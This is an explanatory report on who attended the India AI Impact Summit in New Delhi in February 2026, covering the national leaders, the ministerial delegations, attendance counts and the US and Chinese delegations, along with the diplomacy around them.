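# Who attended the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, February 2026

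## The summit and the national leaders and ministers who came

Prime Minister Narendra Modi hosted the India AI Impact Summit at the Bharat Mandapam convention centre in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. It was the fourth in the series of intergovernmental AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and the first held in the Global South.

Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* describes how the summit series moved away from AI safety. At Bletchley, the United States, China and others signed a declaration acknowledging the risk of losing control of advanced AI. At Seoul in 2024, the companies building the most capable models made commitments on safety testing. President Emmanuel Macron dropped the safety focus at the Paris summit in 2025, and India turned the agenda further towards adoption and economic development. Switzerland will host the next summit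 in Geneva in 2027.

Several events shared the venue in New Delhi, and mixing them up causes much of the confusion about who attended. The largest was the expo, a public exhibition that filled ten arenas and more than 70,000 square metres. According to the Press Information Bureau's *India, Where the AI World Assembles* (2026), the government kept it open for an extra day, Saturday 21 February, because of demand. National leaders, ministers and heads of international bodies spoke at the Leaders' Plenary on 19 February. That evening, company executives met government leaders at the CEO Roundtable. Ministers also had their own plenary.

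### Twenty names on the foreign ministry's list

Indian officials' description of the political turnout soon appeared in several versions. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, printed "20+ Heads of State". *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (DGA Group, 2026) reported "over 20 heads of government", and *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (Jett and Perlo, 2026) reported "at least 20 heads of state and government". These claims differ because a head of state is a country's formal head, a president or monarch, while a head of government runs its administration and is usually a prime minister. Vice-presidents and crown princes are normally neither.

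India's foreign ministry published the names on 14 February, two days before the opening, in a twenty-entry release preserved as High Commission of India, Colombo's *World Leaders at the India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The table below groups the entries by region and rank, and adds the first date on which the ministry's log of visits records each person in India.

| Country | Visitor | Office | Rank | In India by |
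|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatia | Andrej Plenković | Prime minister | Head of government | 18 Feb |
| Estonia | Alar Karis | President | Head of state | 17 Feb |
| Finland | Petteri Orpo | Prime minister | Head of government | 18 Feb |
| France | Emmanuel Macron | President | Head of state | 17 Feb |
| Greece | Kyriakos Mitsotakis | Prime minister | Head of government | 18 Feb |
| Liechtenstein | Hereditary Prince Alois | Regent | Acts as head of state | 18 Feb |
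| Netherlands | Dick Schoof | Prime minister | Head of government | 18 Feb |
| Serbia | Aleksandar Vučić | President | Head of state | 17 Feb |
| Slovakia | Peter Pellegrini | President | Head of state | 18 Feb |
| Spain | Pedro Sánchez | Prime minister | Head of government | 18 Feb |
| Switzerland | Guy Parmelin | President | Head of state | 19 Feb |
| Bhutan | Tshering Tobgay | Prime minister | Head of government | 18 Feb |
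| Brazil | Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva | President | Head of state | 18 Feb |
| Kazakhstan | Olzhas Bektenov | Prime minister | Head of government | 18 Feb |
| Mauritius | Navinchandra Ramgoolam | Prime minister | Head of government | 18 Feb |
| Sri Lanka | Anura Kumara Dissanayake | President | Head of state | 17 Feb |
| Bolivia | Edmand Lara Montano | Vice-president | Neither | 17 Feb |
| Guyana | Bharrat Jagdeo | Vice-president | Neither | 17 Feb |
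| Seychelles | Sebastien Pillay | Vice-president | Neither | 18 Feb |
| United Arab Emirates | Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan | Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi | Neither | 18 Feb |

All twenty people on the pre-summit list came. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) posted a photograph of each arrival or meeting as it happened. Lara, Jagdeo, Vučić, Karis and Dissanayake appear on the first day of arrivals, and Sánchez, Pellegrini, Ramgoolam, Pillay, Lula, Mitsotakis and Tobgay on the second. Parmelin came last, on the morning of the plenary.

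Sixteen of the twenty were heads of state or government, if Alois is included, and the other four were three vice-presidents and the crown prince. Alois is a borderline case because he exercises the powers of Liechtenstein's head of state on behalf of his father, who keeps the title. Only seven of the visitors were strictly heads of state, or eight with Alois, so the magazine's "20+ Heads of State" is more than double the true figure. The Indian list calls Spain's Sánchez "President", but his full title is President of the Government, which is a prime minister's job. IANS's *Presidents of Sri Lanka, Serbia arrive in New Delhi* was more careful, giving "about 20" at head-of-state or head-of-government "level", which leaves room for deputies. "About" may have become "over" because Modi was added to the twenty visitors, making twenty-one, but this is a guess.

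Prime Minister Dick Schoof led the Dutch delegation and met Modi on 19 February, according to the Indian prime minister's office in PMIndia's *Visit of H.E. Mr. Dick Schoof, PM of the Netherlands to India* (2026). The Dutch government's notice, Netherlands and You's *Prime Minister Dick Schoof Visits AI Impact Summit in India*, also says Schoof attended. One consultancy report mistakenly placed his successor, Rob Jetten, in New Delhi.

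### A European majority, and why it came

Eleven of the sixteen leaders were European, which is odd for a summit whose host told the plenary that the priorities of the Global South belong at the centre of AI governance (PMIndia, *PM's remarks in Leaders' Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Lula was the only visiting leader of a large developing country. Bhutan, Sri Lanka and Mauritius are small states with close ties to India, and Kazakhstan sent its prime minister rather than its president.

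Trade is the most likely reason for the tilt toward Europe. India and the European Union had finished negotiating a free trade agreement at a summit in New Delhi on 27 January, three weeks earlier, but it still had to be signed and ratified. India's ambassador to the EU told European viewers that week that it would go through quickly (Tadeo and Jones, 2026, *India's ambassador 'confident' mother of all trade deals with EU*). *Europe backs India's AI push and supports early ratification of trade deal* (Mohan, 2026) reports that the Europeans visiting New Delhi unanimously backed early ratification in their talks with Modi. *Beyond the FTA* (ThePrint, 2026), a Press Trust of India report, describes the agreement and AI as the two dominant subjects of Modi's talks with European leaders.

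The leaders' individual meetings covered more than AI. Sánchez arrived with Spain's ministers of agriculture and digital transformation and a group of technology executives. Spain runs a trade deficit of almost $3 billion with India and wants to sell it more wine and olive oil, so Sánchez also met executives from about a dozen Indian companies to seek investment. Plenković discussed shipbuilding and shipping. Orpo and Modi talked about doubling trade and developing 6G and quantum technology together, and PMIndia's *Meeting of PM with H.E. Mr. Petteri Orpo* (2026) lists the trade agreement before technology. Orpo and Karis both raised Russia's war in Ukraine, and Karis welcomed India's cuts in purchases of Russian fossil fuels.

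The trade deal does not fully explain why these European leaders came. Three of the eleven lead countries outside the EU (Liechtenstein, Serbia and Switzerland). Germany and Italy have at least as much at stake in the agreement as Estonia or Slovakia, but they sent ministers. The leaders also had some interest in AI itself. The Netherlands had co-chaired the working group on AI for economic growth and social good, and the Dutch notice mentions presenting the country as a partner for AI collaboration, alongside trade, investment and talent. Most accounts of what leaders discussed come from the Indian side, which had its own reasons to emphasize the trade deal.

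Lula and Macron, the two best-known guests, built longer trips around the summit. Lula was on a state visit from 18 to 22 February. StratNews Global's *New Delhi Rolls Out Red Carpet For Largest Global Meet On AI* (2026) reports that India's foreign ministry told reporters the main day for bilateral talks was 21 February, after the plenary. Macron began in Mumbai on 17 February, where he and Modi opened a joint "Year of Innovation", and went on to New Delhi the next day. Mohan also calls Macron's trip a state visit, but StratNews Global calls it an official visit, and the foreign ministry's log uses "state visit" only for Lula's.

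Leaders of India's neighbours and Indian Ocean partners could also use the trip to New Delhi for other business. Tobgay thanked Modi for supporting Bhutan's five-year plan and its Gelephu Mindfulness City project. PMIndia's *PM's meeting with Prime Minister of Mauritius* (2026) shows that Ramgoolam was on his second visit in five months and that maritime security, health and education were on the agenda. This other business doesn't make the leaders' attendance insincere, but it does make a head of government's presence at the summit weak evidence of how much that government cares about AI governance.

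### Deputies, ministers and the gaps between them

Britain and Sweden sent deputy prime ministers. David Lammy led the British delegation with the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as UKTN's *Deputy prime minister and AI minister lead UK delegation* reported. Lammy's brief included a hub to make AI work in 40 African languages. Prime Minister Keir Starmer had visited India on trade business in late 2025, which may have made another visit less necessary. Sweden sent Ebba Busch, who was also its minister for energy, business and industry.

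Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, represented the EU. She joined the opening session and the Leaders' Plenary, and launched an office to connect European companies with Indian technology workers. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) reports that she endorsed the closing statement for the bloc. Ministers led the delegations from Germany, Italy, Portugal, Belgium, Ireland, Austria, Cyprus, Norway, Iceland, Latvia and Lithuania.

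Indian officials counted 26 European countries, "the largest European delegations to any technology-focused event in India". Mohan's breakdown lists 24: eleven represented by leaders, two by deputy prime ministers and eleven by ministerial delegations. It also includes a ministerial delegation from the EU itself. The other two countries may have sent ambassadors or officials below ministerial rank. Nine EU members are missing from the breakdown, among them Poland, Denmark and Czechia.

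Lithuania's economy minister, Edvinas Grikšas, presented the country's AI plans at the ministers' plenary. A vice-minister of foreign affairs attended the council of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental body that met alongside the summit. The delegation also included the head of an industry association and a law professor. According to the Embassy of Lithuania in India's *Lithuanian Delegation Participated in the "India AI Impact Summit 2026"* (2026), the Lithuanians also met two junior ministers from the Maldives.

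The foreign ministry announced ministerial delegations from "over 45 countries". If that figure includes the thirteen European countries whose delegations were led by a minister or deputy prime minister, more than thirty delegations came from outside Europe. The Global South therefore probably made up a much larger share of the ministers than of the leaders. Officials later spoke of 60 ministers, while earlier reports had 45. Both could be right, since some delegations had more than one minister. Britain's had two, and Sánchez brought two with him.

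For several major countries the evidence of who came is indirect:

- **Japan and Russia** had national pavilions at the expo. A pavilion shows that companies and agencies came, and says little about the rank of any official.
- **Canada** was on Virkkunen's schedule of meetings, along with New Zealand, Australia, Brazil and Morocco, in European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen in India for summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The schedule dates from the day before the trip.
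- **South Korea**, host of the 2024 summit, had no leader on the list.
- **The Gulf states** had one entry on the list, the Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi.
- **Africa** had two, from Mauritius and Seychelles, both small island states. A joint pavilion stood for the continent at the expo. Nigeria, South Africa, Egypt, Kenya and Ethiopia sent no one at leader level.

Pakistan is not on the leaders' list either. According to GMF's *Going Big on Applied AI*, India and Pakistan fought a four-day conflict in 2025, so a Pakistani leader's absence is unsurprising even if Pakistan was invited. India's state broadcaster reported in *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 begins in New Delhi* (News On AIR, 2026) that the government had invited over a hundred countries, but that figure doesn't show whether Pakistan was one of them.

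António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, was the most senior figure from an international body and was among the speakers at the opening ceremony, along with Modi and Macron. Kristalina Georgieva, managing director of the International Monetary Fund, also came. During the week, IANS reported that 30 international organisations and more than 110 countries were present. The figures were 20 and more than 100 in The Tribune's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with landmark global declarations* (2026), which carried a news-agency report from early March.

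### Counting the crowd

Reported attendance ranges from about 200,000 to about 600,000. News On AIR gave the lowest figure, which counts online registrations on the opening day. Jett and Perlo reported over 250,000 registered attendees by 20 February, and DGA Group reported over 300,000 registered delegates. *Scaling the summit* (2026), published in Shaastra, a science magazine at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, reports over 500,000 "footfalls" in six days. The Tribune's agency report gives about 600,000 "in-person attendees" and 900,000 views of the online streams.

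Most of the gap arises because registrations and visits are different counts. A registration counts a person once, even if they never turn up. A footfall is an entry through the gate, so a student who came on three days counts as three. If 300,000 people had registered and each had come twice on average, the gates would have counted 600,000 entries. The agency wrote "attendees", which would mean 600,000 different people, and that is hard to believe when there were half as many registrations.

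Comparisons with earlier summits have the same problem. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) compares New Delhi's 600,000 recorded participants with a little over 1,000 in Paris and 100 at Bletchley. Bletchley was an invitation-only meeting with no public exhibition on New Delhi's scale. The comparable parts of the New Delhi summit are the plenary and the ministers' sessions, which show far smaller growth in attendance.

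### Endorsing the Declaration without attending

The number of endorsements of the New Delhi Declaration, the summit's non-binding closing statement, is also easy to mistake for attendance. Observers expected the text on Friday 20 February, but it came out late on Saturday with 88 endorsements, according to Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's ministry of electronics and information technology, told NDTV's *We Democratised AI* that these were 86 countries and two international organisations. DGA Group counts 89. Three days after the summit, the total was 91 because Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). By 2 March it was 92.

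Those late additions show why the list of endorsers doesn't reliably show who attended. A government can endorse a text from its own capital after the summit ends. Delegations came from more than 100 countries but the first list had only 86, so some governments attended without endorsing, at least at first. The list also doesn't show how senior each country's representative was. France and Japan count equally as endorsers, though France sent its president and no leader from Japan was listed as attending.

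### Fewer policymakers, or a bigger crowd around them

People at the summit told Jett and Perlo that it was open to far more people than its predecessors but had fewer of the top government and business leaders who make policy. The reporters do not say how many attendees thought so, or which earlier summit they meant. The complaint is doubtful if the comparison is with Bletchley, since only 100 people attended that summit in total, while New Delhi had sixteen national leaders, as well as ministers from dozens of countries. It is more plausible as a complaint about the proportion of leaders among attendees, or about which governments sent lower-ranking officials. Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, led the American delegation, and Chen Jiachang led the Chinese one. Germany, Japan and Britain also came without their heads of government.

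The summit's dates explain some of this. Alanoca and Okolo write that Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House science office, pointed out at the summit that it overlapped with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Ramadan may have kept some leaders of Muslim-majority countries at home, although the Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi and Kazakhstan's prime minister attended.

Explaining India's approach, Krishnan described opening the summit to the public as a deliberate effort to democratise it and give more people access to leading thinkers in AI, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). The Brookings participants noticed the excitement among the young engineers there but found the event "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference", and some policymakers said much the same to Nolan. Krishnan's answer is a fair defence of the expo, but it does not address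 the complaint about who was missing, because admitting 300,000 visitors does not affect whether heads of government attend. However, the organisers closed the venue to the public on 19 February, the most important day for policy, when the leaders spoke. Nelson objected that civil society groups had no part in the main discussions that day, while the heads of the big technology companies did.

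## The United States delegation

Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office, led the American delegation. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) names Jacob Helberg, William Kimmitt and Sergio Gor as officials who joined him. The pre-summit announcements also named Sriram Krishnan and Jeffrey Kessler.

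| Official | Office | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Kratsios | Director, White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Confirmed |
| Jacob Helberg | Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs | Confirmed |
| William Kimmitt | Under Secretary of Commerce for International Trade, whose agency promotes exports | Confirmed |
| Sergio Gor | Ambassador to India, and special envoy to South and Central Asia | Confirmed |
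| Sriram Krishnan | Senior White House policy adviser on AI | Confirmed |
| Jeffrey Kessler | Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security, whose bureau restricts exports | Announced only |

Kessler's attendance is uncertain. New India Abroad (2026) listed him in early February, and B360 Nepal quoted a post by Kratsios that included him in "Team USA in Delhi". The White House's account of the day doesn't mention him. That doesn't prove he was absent, because the account also omits Krishnan, whose public appearances, including a panel in New Delhi on 18 February, confirm that he attended. There is no similar evidence for Kessler.

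The announcements and the White House's account list no one from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that evaluates advanced AI models. The center was called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it. Some of its staff may have travelled without being named, since the center will help run a project on standards for AI agents that Kratsios announced in New Delhi.

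### A lower rank than in Paris

Kratsios was the highest-ranking American at the summit, as Jett and Perlo noted. He ranked below Vice President J.D. Vance, who led the delegation to Paris in February 2025, and Vice President Kamala Harris, who attended the Bletchley summit in 2023. The Seoul summit is a poor comparison because its leaders' session was held by video.

One explanation is that the US government cared less about this summit than about the earlier ones. Another is that it wanted to sell American technology there and sent the officials responsible for that. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) leans towards the second, describing a shift from diplomatic engagement to industrial policy and commercial partnerships. Ratna, in *India, AI and America's new 'Global South' strategy*, goes further, arguing that the administration chose to launch its export push in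 New Delhi because India had designed the summit around adoption.

The choice of officials below the top rank supports the second explanation. Shortly before the Paris summit, Deccan Herald carried a Reuters report that the administration had cancelled plans to send Commerce and Homeland Security officials, including AI Safety Institute staff. The only officials it named as accompanying Vance were Krishnan and Lynne Parker, both from the White House science office. The New Delhi delegation had a less senior leader than Vance, but it included at least two under secretaries, two ranks below a department head, who both had economic briefs.

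The comparison with the Paris summit is not entirely fair. The administration was three weeks old at the time, and the Senate had not yet confirmed Kratsios. President Donald Trump did not create the American AI Exports Program until July 2025, by executive order. Some of the difference in expertise is therefore due to how few officials the administration had in place in early 2025. Timing also explains some of the difference in rank, since Vance was on a European trip that took him to the Munich Security Conference later that week.

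### What the delegation came to sell

Kimmitt's trip began with company visits in Bengaluru, India's technology hub, where his team went to Google DeepMind, the energy company Chevron's engineering centre, the drugmaker Biocon and the investor South Park Commons on 17 February, according to the International Trade Administration (2026). The Tribune's *US Trade team in India, to participate in AI Impact Summit* describes the product on offer as packages of specialised hardware, data storage, AI models, cybersecurity and applications for particular industries. On 18 February Gor joined a closed-door lunch with executives from Adobe, Microsoft, the investment firm General Catalyst and other companies, according to the business group USISPF (2026), which hosted it. Digital Watch's *Partnering on American AI Exports* (2026) records that Helberg, Gor and Krishnan also took part in a session on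 American AI exports.

Kratsios spoke to a plenary session for governments on Friday 20 February, the day after the national leaders spoke. His best-known line was "We totally reject global governance of AI". *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) argues that rules for AI should be local because they must serve the needs of particular people. Kratsios said that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He also criticised the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance by name for its "general atmosphere of fear".

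Most of the speech, however, was a sales pitch for American AI. Kratsios defined "real AI sovereignty" as owning and using the best available technology for the benefit of one's own people. He argued that no country can build every layer of AI by itself, so a government that waits until it can will fall behind. He said governments should buy the best components from American companies now, while their own firms develop theirs. He reminded the audience that Trump had repealed a Biden-era export rule that put India in a second tier of buyers.

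He then announced several programmes to help countries buy and use the "American AI stack", the government's name for American chips, cloud services, models and applications:

- **The National Champions Initiative** will include partner countries' leading AI companies in the export packages, so that a government does not have to choose between American technology and its own industry.
- **The Tech Corps**, which Kratsios called the Tech Prosperity Corps, is a branch of the Peace Corps, the American volunteer service. It will send technically skilled volunteers to help buyers put AI to work in public services.
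- **New financing** will come from a fund at the World Bank and from American lenders and aid agencies, including the Export-Import Bank.
- **The AI Agent Standards Initiative** will develop common, secure standards for AI systems that act on their own.

The first three announcements deal with practical obstacles to a sale: local industry, skills and money. They also required work by the Commerce and Treasury departments, the Peace Corps and several lenders, which suggests that Washington cared about the summit. But Kratsios did not give the amount of financing or the number of volunteers, so the announcements show Washington's sales strategy more clearly than how much it would spend on it.

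### Pax Silica

India signed the non-binding Pax Silica declaration the same day. The State Department had launched the Pax Silica initiative in December 2025 to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and critical minerals among countries it trusts. Gor and Helberg spoke at the ceremony. Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) called the ceremony a sign that India and the United States were resetting ties after a turbulent year. They had fallen out over India's purchases of Russian oil, Fortune (2026) noted, and had just agreed to a trade deal that cut American tariffs on Indian goods from 25 to 18 percent.

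India's signing of Pax Silica was the main result of the week for American business. Crenshaw (2026), a senior vice president of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, wrote that the summit had produced fewer policy outcomes than its predecessors but called India's signature "a significant achievement". The signing is also the best evidence that the delegation's membership matched its purpose, because Pax Silica belongs to the State Department's economic side, which Helberg runs, and India could sign without a vice president present.

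It is less clear how much India gained. Ten more partners, including the EU and Germany, joined the initiative in June, bringing the total to 24. But *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that several participants at a July meeting of policy experts questioned what it had to offer without a public framework or roadmap.

### The "bedrock" remark and the fear of dependence

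The American sales pitch met resistance before Kratsios spoke. On 18 February Krishnan said that the United States wanted the world to use the American AI stack, and that it should be the "bedrock" on which allies build. Critics replied that India should develop its own foundational models so as not to depend too heavily on the United States. Pawan Khera, a leader of the opposition Congress party, described the arrangement as "American AI infrastructure, Indian data" and asked why Modi had said nothing about it, NewsX (2026) reported. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, said "This is why brain drain is costly" after hearing the Chennai-born Krishnan argue for the American position, according to Business Today (2026).

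Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), who lead the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy network, had made a broader criticism on the opening day. In *US Delegation Heads to India AI Summit Intent on 'Domination'*, they argued that Washington had replaced shared rules with a strategy of dominance that treats allies "as customers rather than partners". They expected the delegation to win some deals, but also expected other countries to respond by investing in their own AI and diversifying their suppliers. Consensus Drift's *What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI* provides some evidence for this, counting about 130 government-backed sovereign AI projects outside the United States and China, up from roughly 50 in 2024. Reducing reliance on foreign technology is a recurring aim of these projects, so many governments want sovereignty partly as protection against the US technology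 stack that Washington says will provide it.

Kratsios told Jett and Perlo that exporting the American stack "doesn't mean that it's 100% American content", because other countries have strong companies at certain layers. In the speech he promised that American firms could build AI infrastructure abroad and hand it over: "They build it; it's yours." Brookings took this language as a sign that the administration was willing to adapt its pitch to local needs. Kratsios did answer the complaint that Indian companies would be shut out. But critics also worried that Washington could later cut off a country that had come to rely on American AI, and owning a data centre gives little protection against that if the model running in it belongs to an American company.

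That worry proved justified in June, when the administration ordered the American AI company Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Kerry, *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, 2026). Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios that the order showed decision-makers no longer followed the strategy behind the export programme (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Chatham House (*The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

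Kessler, the official whose trip to New Delhi is unconfirmed, defended the restrictions before Congress in July on national security grounds. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that he called them a step towards government-wide standards for reviewing advanced models. Tanner and colleagues found that many Pax Silica members were by then seeking reassurance that they would keep access to American models. At the signing in New Delhi, Helberg had said "no to weaponised dependency", according to New Kerala's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Declaration, Rejects "Weaponised Dependency"*.

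### Why Washington endorsed the Declaration

The United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year after it had refused to sign the Paris summit's statement. Brookings finds this noteworthy because the administration has withdrawn from several international organisations. The Declaration refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks, and Brookings infers that Washington may be open to cooperation of that kind, though it opposes binding rules and new global institutions.

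This can't be the whole explanation, because the Paris statement was non-binding too, as CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* points out. The Declaration's content probably mattered more, since it contained little for this administration to oppose. It promotes wide adoption of AI as a source of economic growth, which was also Kratsios's message. According to IAPS, it consists largely of aspirational language from past UN resolutions and never mentions frontier AI (the most capable models) or its risks.

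The timing suggests that the relationship with India was another reason to endorse the Declaration. The text came out one day after the Pax Silica ceremony, and a refusal would have embarrassed a host that Washington had just courted. Neither Kratsios's speech nor the White House's account of the day mentions the Declaration.

### Geneva in July, Paris in November

Two later meetings show whether the endorsement marked a wider change. The first was the UN dialogue that Kratsios had criticised, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The United States had been absent from its launch in September 2025 but took part this time, at a low level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary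 finally published* (2026).

The second was a meeting that Macron hosted on 9 November to agree the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The text (Élysée, 2026, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*) commits its supporters to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, took part, but the United States did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Only six countries signed (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain), so the American position was not unusual.

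| Meeting | Senior American | American response |
|---|---|---|
| Paris summit, February 2025 | Vice President Vance | Refused the statement |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Kratsios, White House science director | Endorsed the Declaration |
| UN dialogue, Geneva, July 2026 | Strickland, adviser in Kratsios's office | Gave a speech |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Treasury Secretary Bessent | Did not sign |

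The rank of the American representative was a poor guide to American support at these meetings. The United States sent a vice president and a cabinet secretary to the two meetings whose texts it did not join, and a less senior official to the one whose text it endorsed. It opposed global governance all year, but its lack of interest in AI risks did not last. In June, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models. The Treasury is one of the scheme's lead agencies, which may be why Bessent joined the Paris discussion.

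By then Washington was pursuing AI security through smaller arrangements of its own. In September, Bessent proposed that the United States and China set up a system to alert each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Within a week of the Paris Call, the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

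## The Chinese delegation

Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation and spoke at the plenary on 19 February. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, nonetheless called China "all but absent". That description is nearly accurate for Chinese companies but less fair to the Chinese government, which sent an official of the same rank as at Bletchley and endorsed the New Delhi Declaration.

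### An invitation in December, an answer in February

S. Krishnan of India's IT ministry confirmed at a press briefing in late December 2025 that India had formally invited China, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Invites China to Participate in AI Impact Summit* (2025). India invited around 140 countries, but China's invitation attracted special attention because relations had been poor since a deadly border clash in 2020, after which India banned dozens of Chinese apps, including TikTok. Relations began to recover in August 2025, when Modi met President Xi Jinping at a regional summit in Tianjin, and direct flights and tourist visas later resumed.

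Krishnan did not say whether China would come. *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper, asked Chinese analysts why India had publicised the invitation before China had answered (*India invites China to AI summit, eyes balance between global tech powers*, 2025). Zhu Rongsheng, a researcher at a Chinese AI think tank, thought India wanted the prestige of hosting both leading AI powers and better relations with Beijing.

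The first news that China would attend came from George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group. He said on 3 February that a vice minister from the science ministry would lead a delegation, according to CNBC's *China set to attend India’s upcoming AI summit signaling improving relations* (2026). He was relying on conversations with government contacts, and neither the Indian embassy in Beijing nor the Chinese ministries immediately answered CNBC's questions. Pratik Mathur, India's consul general in Shanghai, then confirmed on WeChat that China would take part. *China to Join US at India’s Global AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported his statement on 10 February, six days before the summit opened.

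Indian media mostly took the decision to mean that relations were thawing. IANS's *China likely to send delegation to India’s AI Summit amid improving ties* called it a fresh sign of gradual improvement, and NDTV's *China Joins India's AI Impact Summit, Signalling Thaw In Tech Diplomacy* quoted Mathur on the "growing positive momentum" between the two countries. Mathur's job is to improve relations with China, so his statement is better evidence of India's hopes than of China's intentions.

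### One vice minister and a list of researchers

NDTV also named seven researchers and institute heads it expected to accompany Chen. The main Chinese account of the trip, *I-AIIG Attends AI Impact Summit 2026 Working Group Meetings and Side Events* (2026), from Tsinghua University's I-AIIG, credits the science ministry as its source. It confirms that Chen attended but names none of the seven.

| Delegate | Position | Attendance |
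|---|---|---|
| Chen Jiachang | Vice minister of science and technology | Confirmed |
| Wang Jingyu | Assistant researcher, Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua University | Confirmed |
| Unnamed officials | Foreign ministry, science ministry and Chinese embassy in India | Confirmed |
| Liu Quan, Shi Chen and Liang Jiawei | Scholars, China Center for Information Industry Development | Announced only |
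| Xu Jia and Cong Yiwen | Chair and vice-chair, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Announced only |
| Liu Yuechen | President, Shanghai AI Research Institute | Announced only |
| Xu Yuan | President, Beijing Institute of Technology | Announced only |

The seven may well have attended, since the Chinese account mentions "expert representatives" without listing them all. But NDTV misspelled Chen's name, so some of the other names and titles could be wrong too.

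Some of China's participation was out of public view. Liang Zheng, vice dean of the Tsinghua institute, was the Chinese expert in the summit's working group on resilience, innovation and efficiency. He took part in several rounds of consultations before the summit and sent detailed recommendations on its final documents. Wang went to the working group meetings in India and to a side event that Brookings co-hosted on the science of frontier AI safety. Chen met representatives of other governments and international organisations on the sidelines.

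### What Chen said and left out

Chen presented the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that Xi proposed in 2023. China's state broadcaster, CGTN (2026), summarised the approach as a "multi-polar governance system" that respects national sovereignty. Chen said that AI brought every country opportunities and risks, and promised to help carry out a United Nations resolution on building AI skills and capacity in poorer countries. According to IAPS, he also praised open-source AI and promoted China's annual World AI Conference in Shanghai.

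Little of this was new, but IAPS noticed that Chen did not mention the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that China had proposed at the Shanghai conference in 2025. Beijing was still interested in the idea. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* records that Xi and a vice foreign minister had both promoted it at other international meetings, although details were sparse. Chen may have had nothing to add yet, or he may have judged that New Delhi was the wrong place to recruit members for an organisation based in Shanghai, because India was using the summit to present itself as the voice of the Global South.

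China's endorsement of the Declaration was consistent with its earlier policy. It had signed the Paris summit's statement a year earlier, when the United States and Britain refused. The New Delhi text also borrowed from UN resolutions, which suited China because Chen had just argued for working through the UN.

### The same rank as Bletchley, well below Paris

China sent a much more senior official, Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, to Paris in February 2025. He attended as Xi's "special representative", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, and belongs to the Politburo, the 24 officials at the top of the Communist Party. But China had sent a vice minister to Bletchley in 2023, and Concordia AI described Zhang's trip at the time as a significant step up, so Chen's rank was low only in comparison with Paris.

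The Chinese were also more visible in Paris. At a side event, a group of universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of other countries. The keynote speaker was Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua professor whom the Carnegie Endowment (2025) identifies as China's only winner of the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, discussed the association's mission at another event.

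NDTV's list for New Delhi includes nobody of similar standing, and the delegation launched nothing comparable there. However, if the announced researchers came, three of the association's eight founding institutions had people at the summit: Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Center for Information Industry Development.

### The missing companies

CNBC had reported that Chinese businesses were expected to take part, but DGA Group found them absent. It pointed to the "incongruity" of their absence from a summit so interested in open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and adapt. Developing countries can use these models to build applications in local languages cheaply and with less dependence on foreign suppliers. Chinese laboratories dominate this field, so DGA Group expected governments across the Global South to be receptive to them.

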